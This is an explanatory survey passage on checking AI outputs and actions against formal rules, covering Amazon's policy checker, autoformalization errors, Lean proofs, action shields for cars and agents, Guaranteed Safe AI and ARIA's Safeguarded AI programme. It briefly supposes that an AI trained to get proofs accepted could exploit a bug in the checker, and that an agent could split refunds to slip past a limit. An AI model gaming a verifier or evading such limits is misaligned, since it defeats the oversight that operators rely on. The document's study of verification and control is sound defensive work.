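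An older experiment altered the facts themselves. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, trained question-answering systems with a graph of common-sense facts and then corrupted the graph without retraining them. These are the accuracies for the better of two systems:

| Graph supplied | OpenBookQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
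| None (a system trained without a graph) | 62.0% | 53.4% |
| Original | 68.0% | 57.2% |
| Each relation replaced by an implausible one | 67.6% | 52.2% |
| All but ten facts deleted | 67.6% | 51.0% |
| Relations replaced by a program trained to preserve accuracy | 67.7% | 55.5% |

On OpenBookQA, the graph seemed to raise the score by six points, but nearly all of this gain remained after Raman and colleagues deleted almost every fact. The system can't have been relying on those facts in the way its explanations implied. The facts mattered more on CommonsenseQA, where simple corruption removed the whole gain. Even there, the trained program could make the relations implausible and still keep about half of the gain.

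These systems used much older language models and took in the graph as numbers, so the results don't carry over directly to GCR. GCR's general model scores poorly when given irrelevant paths, which suggests that it does respond to the paths it receives. To test whether it relies on a particular path, someone could change 2014 to 2016 in every path about Lou Seal's team and ask the question again. If the model still answered 2014, the answer would have come from its training. Luo and colleagues report no such test.

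Even this test would treat the model as a black box. Linking the graph to the model's hidden states could be more informative, depending on whether the method feeds the graph into the model or identifies entities in its hidden states. *Topology-Aware Reasoning over Incomplete Knowledge Graph with Graph-Based Soft Prompting* (2026) describes a network that turns part of a graph into vectors and feeds them to a language model. The vectors give the model information about the graph's structure, which can help when an edge is missing. They don't show which entities the model's later states represent, and they are harder for an auditor to read than a written path.

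To check whether a model uses the Giants as an intermediate step in reaching the answer 2014, researchers would have to replace the model's internal representation of the team with that of another team and see whether the answer changes to match. Anthropic did this kind of swap with "Texas" and "California" in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

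## Checking outputs and actions against formal rules

GCR guarantees that the paths a model cites exist in a knowledge graph, but it doesn't check the final answer. Other systems test the answer, or the action a model is about to take, against rules written in logic. These systems don't depend on how the model works, so they can check any model, including a frontier model whose weights are secret. The hard part is writing the right rules and translating ordinary language into logic.

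### How Amazon checks an answer against a policy

An airline whose chatbot wrongly promises a refund could face a legal claim. Amazon Web Services sells a service, Automated Reasoning checks, to catch such mistakes. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The results below come from a later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues.

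The company supplies its written policy. A language model splits the document into passages and translates each one into variables and logical rules. A program then merges variables that mean the same thing, and people can inspect the rules and try them on test cases. This can be a lot of work. One 274-page document produced 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules.

When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into a premise (the facts it assumes) and a conclusion. A solver checks whether the three translations mean the same thing, even if they are written differently. By default, the service gives a verdict only if all three agree.

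Suppose a company's policy is that employees need at least one year of service to get parental leave and must submit form HR-101. In logic, an employee qualifies exactly when both conditions are true. The chatbot tells someone that they qualify because they have worked there for two years. The premise is "service = 2 years" and the conclusion is "qualifies". The solver then looks for a case that fits the policy and the premise but makes the conclusion false, and for another that makes it true:

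| Chatbot's answer | Can the conclusion be false? | Can it be true? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| You have two years' service, so you qualify | Yes, without the form | Yes, with the form | Satisfiable |
| You have two years' service and sent the form, so you qualify | No | Yes | Valid |
| You have three months' service, so you qualify | Yes | No | Invalid |

"Satisfiable" means the answer might be right or wrong. The service returns both cases, so the chatbot can detect that its answer left out the form.

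A "Valid" verdict proves that the answer follows from the formulas, because the solver has ruled out every counterexample. The solver takes the premises as given, so the answer in the second row is "Valid" even if the employee has actually worked there for three months. The verdict also depends on how the word "need" was translated. Strictly, the policy lists only necessary conditions, so a literal translation would never let anyone prove that they qualify. If the translator left out the form, the incomplete answer in the first row would wrongly become "Valid".

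A refund policy from the airline Ryanair shows how the solver can expose a bad translation. One sentence rules out refunds for passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. The exceptions, such as being denied boarding, come much later in the document. The automatic translation turned these into two rules without connecting them:

- If the flight operated and the passenger did not travel, there is no refund.
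- If the airline denied the passenger boarding, there is a refund.

No outcome satisfies both rules for a passenger who was denied boarding on a flight that operated. The chatbot correctly promised this passenger a refund, but the service returned the verdict "Impossible". It also returned the two conflicting rules, so that a person could add the missing exception. The service has to check for contradictions first, because every conclusion follows from contradictory statements. Otherwise, it could "prove" both that the passenger gets a refund and that the passenger doesn't.

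The solver can also find cases that a language model dismisses. In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park, and the ordinary senior price is $35.75. Two Claude models from 2025 agreed with a chatbot that the money was not enough. The solver found that buying $15 of credits for $9 brings the total down to $35.34, even though using credits reduces the senior discount.

### What 99% soundness means

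In logic, a sound system never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word more loosely. They define soundness as one minus the share of all decisions in which the service wrongly approves an answer. They tested 563 question-and-answer pairs three times each, for 1,689 decisions. The service wrongly approved an answer in ten of them, so soundness was 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%.

A checker that never approved anything would score 100% on this measure, so it has to be read alongside others:

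| Method | Soundness | Valid answers confirmed | Approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's service, three translations | 99.4% | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Amazon's service, one translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three language models judging directly | 98.2% | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| LINC, an earlier logic-based system | 99.9% | 6.6% | 1.3% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares repeated answers | 93.0% | 86.3% | 10.8% |

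Amazon's service failed to confirm 85% of the valid answers. An and colleagues argue that this is acceptable in regulated industries because a false approval does more harm than a delay, and the chatbot can revise an unconfirmed answer or pass it to a person. Their argument is reasonable, but a company would still need another way to handle most valid answers.

About one in 18 of the answers the service approved was wrong. A customer who reads "Valid" probably cares more about this figure than about soundness. But the figure depends on the mix of right and wrong answers, and a third of those in the test were wrong by design. If a chatbot were right 95% of the time and the service's error rates stayed the same, only about one approval in 160 would be wrong. An and colleagues made most of the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition, and they acknowledge that real chatbots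 may make different mistakes.

Revising answers raises the share that the service approves. On policies from six businesses, that share rose from 9% to 46% after a chatbot revised its answers up to three times. But each revision also gives a wrong answer another chance to pass. On the original test questions, ten rounds of revision raised approvals from 10.5% to 23.6%. The researchers then asked a group of language models to judge the final answers, and the models rejected some that the service had approved, about 10% of the total. The models reject many correct answers too, so this is not an error rate, but it means that the 99.4% may not hold after repeated revision.

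### Errors left in translation

The solver's reasoning is exact, so the wrong approvals almost certainly come from translation errors or from mistakes in the test's labels. Comparing three models' translations catches errors that only one model makes, but if all three misread a sentence in the same way, the error passes. The three models also share one translation of the policy, so an error there affects every answer.

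When a language model translates a problem into a formal language, correct syntax is little evidence of correct meaning. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test in which models translated planning problems this way. The output was grammatical in 96.1% of cases, but GPT-4o gave the right meaning only 24.8% of the time, and the best model trained for the task reached 34.2%. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and newer models probably do better, but a verifier checking the wrong formula can still find no violation in an unsafe plan.

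*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, by Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, proposes a check that doesn't need a known correct formula for comparison. A model translates a legal rule into logic, then back into English, and then into logic again, and a solver tests whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they differ, the method looks for the step that went wrong and tries to repair it. However, the check would miss a misreading that stays the same through every translation. If the model takes "within 30 days" to exclude the thirtieth day and says so in its English version, the second formula will match the first.

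People can correct such errors if they know what the policy should mean. After several hours of human work on the Ryanair rules, the service confirmed 45.5% of valid answers, up from 25%, and its wrong approvals fell from two to none. The test contained only 18 answers that the service should have rejected, so it could still approve up to 15% of such answers, at 95% confidence. The people who revised the rules also ran some of the test cases while they worked.

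The document left some questions unanswered. For example, it offered a refund for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who travelled anyway could claim it, which only the airline can settle.

Inspecting the formal rules is also hard, even for specialists. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025) studied access control policies, the rules that determine who can reach which data in a cloud system. They built a tool that produces a readable description of the requests a policy allows. A language model simplifies the description, and the tool counts how many requests the simplified version classifies differently. If there are too many, it shows the exact version instead. On the hardest part of a user study, the tool raised people's accuracy in reviewing policy changes from 39% to 93%. Tools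 like this may strengthen a guarantee more than a faster solver would, because an error in the rules undermines every proof that uses them.

### Compliance checks in finance and public services

A system can translate rules into logic without enforcing them. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2025) describes an Amazon system that answers questions about company accounts. The system got 94.7% of answers right, compared with 52.4% for one that only retrieved documents. Most of the gain came from letting the model use a calculator, Python and web search, while the formal accounting rules added 4.3 percentage points. A language model had translated these rules into logic, but the system put them into the model's prompt as guidance, and no solver checked the answers. The rules therefore only encourage compliance, as a training penalty does, and the word "verified" in the system's full name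 overstates what it does.

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) use a solver to check the explanations given for decisions instead of the decisions themselves. When California refuses someone food assistance, it must send a notice giving the legal reason. The researchers had a language model turn the eligibility rules into logic, encoded the explanations and facts from 50 appeal cases, and tested whether each explanation was consistent with the law. When an explanation is inconsistent, the solver returns a small set of conflicting statements, which the system links to the relevant legal provisions. A claimant could use this result in an appeal without knowing anything about the software that made the decision.

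Some explanations that looked reasonable to human readers contained violations. An inconsistent explanation does not mean the decision was wrong, since the person may have been ineligible for another reason. A consistent explanation is weaker evidence than a "Valid" result from Amazon's system, because it only has to avoid contradicting the law. In the parental leave example, "you have two years' service, so you qualify" would count as consistent.

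### A proof with an exact specification

In mathematics, people can often state exactly what they want to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has a real part of ½. The function is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, found with the company's model Claude. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that the proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean and that the communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks.

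Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps, so nobody has to check the proof line by line. The check is the same whether a mathematician, a language model or a random search produced the step. *Position* (2026) contrasts this with using a second language model as the judge. A learned judge sometimes accepts a false step, so its approval is only probabilistic evidence that a proof is correct, however good the model that wrote it.

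People still have to check the theorem's statement, including the definitions it uses. If the Lean definition of the zeta function were wrong, the proof would be a correct proof of something else, and if the theorem's assumptions contradicted each other, it would be vacuously true. Checking the statement is much easier than checking the proof, because the statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it should be. The definitions also come with other theorems that would probably fail if the definitions were wrong.

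The other is the checker, since a bug in its kernel could let a false proof through. An AI system trained to get its proofs accepted might find such a bug. Running independent checkers makes this much less likely, because they would all need a matching bug. Reviewers also check which axioms the proof uses, because adding a false axiom would make anything provable. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed both the original proof and a later version with only 76,000 lines.

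The guarantee covers the theorem, not the model that helped prove it. Checking against a refund policy cannot give as strong a guarantee, because people dispute what the policy means and someone has to establish the facts about passengers that it depends on.

### Shields

A shield applies the same kind of check to a network's actions, blocking or replacing any that would break a formal rule before they reach the machine the network controls. Developers can keep using the network, however large or unreadable it is, instead of replacing it with a verified decision tree.

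A rule such as "don't hit anything" isn't enough, because an action can be harmless now and still make a collision unavoidable. The shield must therefore allow only actions that leave the system able to avoid a collision. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 16 metres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and the network chooses an action every half second. The car's stopping distance is its speed squared divided by twice its braking rate, or 10 metres.

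| Proposed action | Distance left after half a second | Distance needed to stop | Shield's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same speed | 11.0 m | 10.0 m | Allow |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.75 m | 12.1 m | Block, and brake instead |

Every permitted action leaves the car enough room to stop, so it can still brake in time at the next decision. Repeating this argument for each step proves that the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network proposes. The proof doesn't require knowing the network's weights.

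The shield needs accurate measurements and an accurate description of the car. If the sensor reads 16 metres when the true distance is 14, the shield lets the car keep its speed. The car then has 9 metres left and needs 10 to stop. If the reading is correct but the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, it needs 12.5 metres and has 11. Engineers can allow for both problems by assuming that the reading may be 2 metres too high and the road may be wet. The shield would then make the car brake at once. The proof holds as long as the sensor error and braking stay within those margins, but wider margins make the car slower and less useful.

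Margins do not help if the car's vision system fails to detect the obstacle. The shield gets its symbols from that system, so it can inherit reasoning shortcuts like those of the driving model that labelled pedestrians as red lights. Marra and colleagues note that uncertainty about perception may require probabilistic guarantees, and that looking further ahead can greatly increase the computation. They also point out that a shield can be used during training, where it keeps the system from trying unsafe actions in order to learn about them.

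Software agents are in some ways easier to shield than cars, because databases record their surroundings exactly. *LEANGUARD* (2026) uses a checker proved correct in Lean to decide whether an AI agent may make a proposed tool call, such as sending a payment. The checker considers the policy, the current state of the system and what the agent has already done. Without that history, an agent could evade a $500 limit on refunds to one customer by making ten refunds of $100. The guarantee assumes that people have reviewed the policy and that the recorded state is trustworthy. The checker can't detect a payment to a fraudster if the records list the fraudster as a supplier.

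### Guaranteed Safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose using the same approach for AI systems much more capable than people. Their framework has three parts, all of which appear in a simple form in the car's shield. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, as the equations of motion do for the car. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks a proof that the AI's actions meet the specification according to the world model.

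The specification can allow some risk. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* gives the example of an upper limit on the probability of harm, relative to what would happen if the AI did nothing. The world model can also include uncertainty, so the proof covers a range of possible worlds instead of one best guess.

The AI can do most of the work, including finding the proof, without anyone having to trust it. It submits a certificate, a mathematical object that is much easier to check than to find, such as the Lyapunov function used to prove the cart-pole controller stable. In the original plan, a "gatekeeper" would let powerful AI systems act only when they supplied a valid certificate.

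Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro made a related proposal in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). A network would first learn a skill from data. Other AI tools would then extract what it had learned as ordinary code and prove that the code meets its specification. People would run the code instead of the network. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark cites as evidence the addition program that MIPS extracted from a recurrent network, along with the program's Dafny proof. He also argues that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as selling a drug without them is.

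The addition experiment shows that every step of the plan is possible for a small task. But MIPS failed on about half of its simple test tasks, and nobody has extracted the skills of a frontier model in this way. Unlike addition, "give good medical advice" has no exact specification, so even perfect extraction would leave nothing definite to prove. The plan looks more practical if an AI system writes the code and its proof directly, which avoids extraction, but this works only for tasks that conventional code can do.

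### Objections and replies

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proposals for formal verification will not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term, mainly because a proof is about symbols and not the physical world. For example, before NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers formally checked its software for certain internal faults, but the check did not cover the landing itself or the possibility of a broken transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to programming. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

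Many harms are also too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would have to predict its effects on the human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Misinformation is even harder to model, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context, and it is unclear whose minds the model would have to include.

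Even with a perfect model, a verifier would need to know the state of the world when the AI acts. Dickson cites a project at Google that mapped one-millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that rate would produce a million times as much.

A reply posted with the essay argues that this criticism addresses a stronger claim than the proposals make. Building a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make listed pathogens does not require simulating a human body. Other examples in the proposals include computers that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area or after a set time. Proponents add that they do not have to verify arbitrary systems, because engineers can design new ones so that a proof is possible.

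This is a good reply for threats that people can list. A program can compare a DNA order with every sequence on a list, and someone can prove that it never misses a match. But the guarantee covers only the list, so a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought of would pass. Software has the same limit. Someone can prove that a program never leaks its password, but proving that it never damages any other system would require a description of all those systems, including the faults their owners don't know about. Dickson's objection therefore remains strong against any general promise that an AI will do no harm.

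Dickson also expected progress in AI to come too late to help much with formal models. AI systems have since become very good at finding proofs. *Position* cites a 2025 system that scored 95% on miniF2F, a test of competition mathematics, with Lean checking every accepted step. This ability to find proofs removes one obstacle to verification, but it doesn't supply a model of the human body or a definition of misinformation.

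In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants researchers to pursue a range of methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

The largest attempt to put these ideas into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It started in 2024 under Dalrymple and was meant to show that frontier AI could do useful work with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical settings, such as energy networks and clinical trials. ARIA hoped this would build support for requiring gatekeepers for powerful AI.

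The programme has since changed direction. In November 2025, ARIA cancelled its plan to spend £18 million on an organisation that would develop the machine-learning side of the system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. In May 2026, Ammann, who now directs the programme, added that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

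The new target avoids much of the force of Dickson's objections, though neither explanation mentions them. Software runs on symbols, so a world model of a program can be close to exact. HACMS, a US military research programme, has already shown that formally verified components, including the seL4 operating-system kernel, could withstand sustained attacks by expert testers, even in a manned helicopter. The proofs took a great deal of human effort, which AI could now reduce. Dalrymple's leading idea in 2025 was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet.

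ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate group will attack each finished system. This is sensible even when the proof is correct, because attackers look for what the specification and its assumptions leave out, such as a hardware fault or a stolen key.

Some work toward the older goal continues. ARIA's *Funded projects* still lists active work on world models and on certifying AI agents, including work by a team at Oxford. But the programme ends in 2027, and its first products will protect computer systems from attack, including attack by AI, rather than guarantee that an AI system behaves well.

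As AI systems produce more of the proofs, people have to shift their attention to the specifications. Ammann wants tools that help reviewers find hidden assumptions and unexpected cases, and ways for affected people to help decide which risks are acceptable. A regulator who receives a proof from a company would also need to know that it applies to the version of the system the company actually runs.
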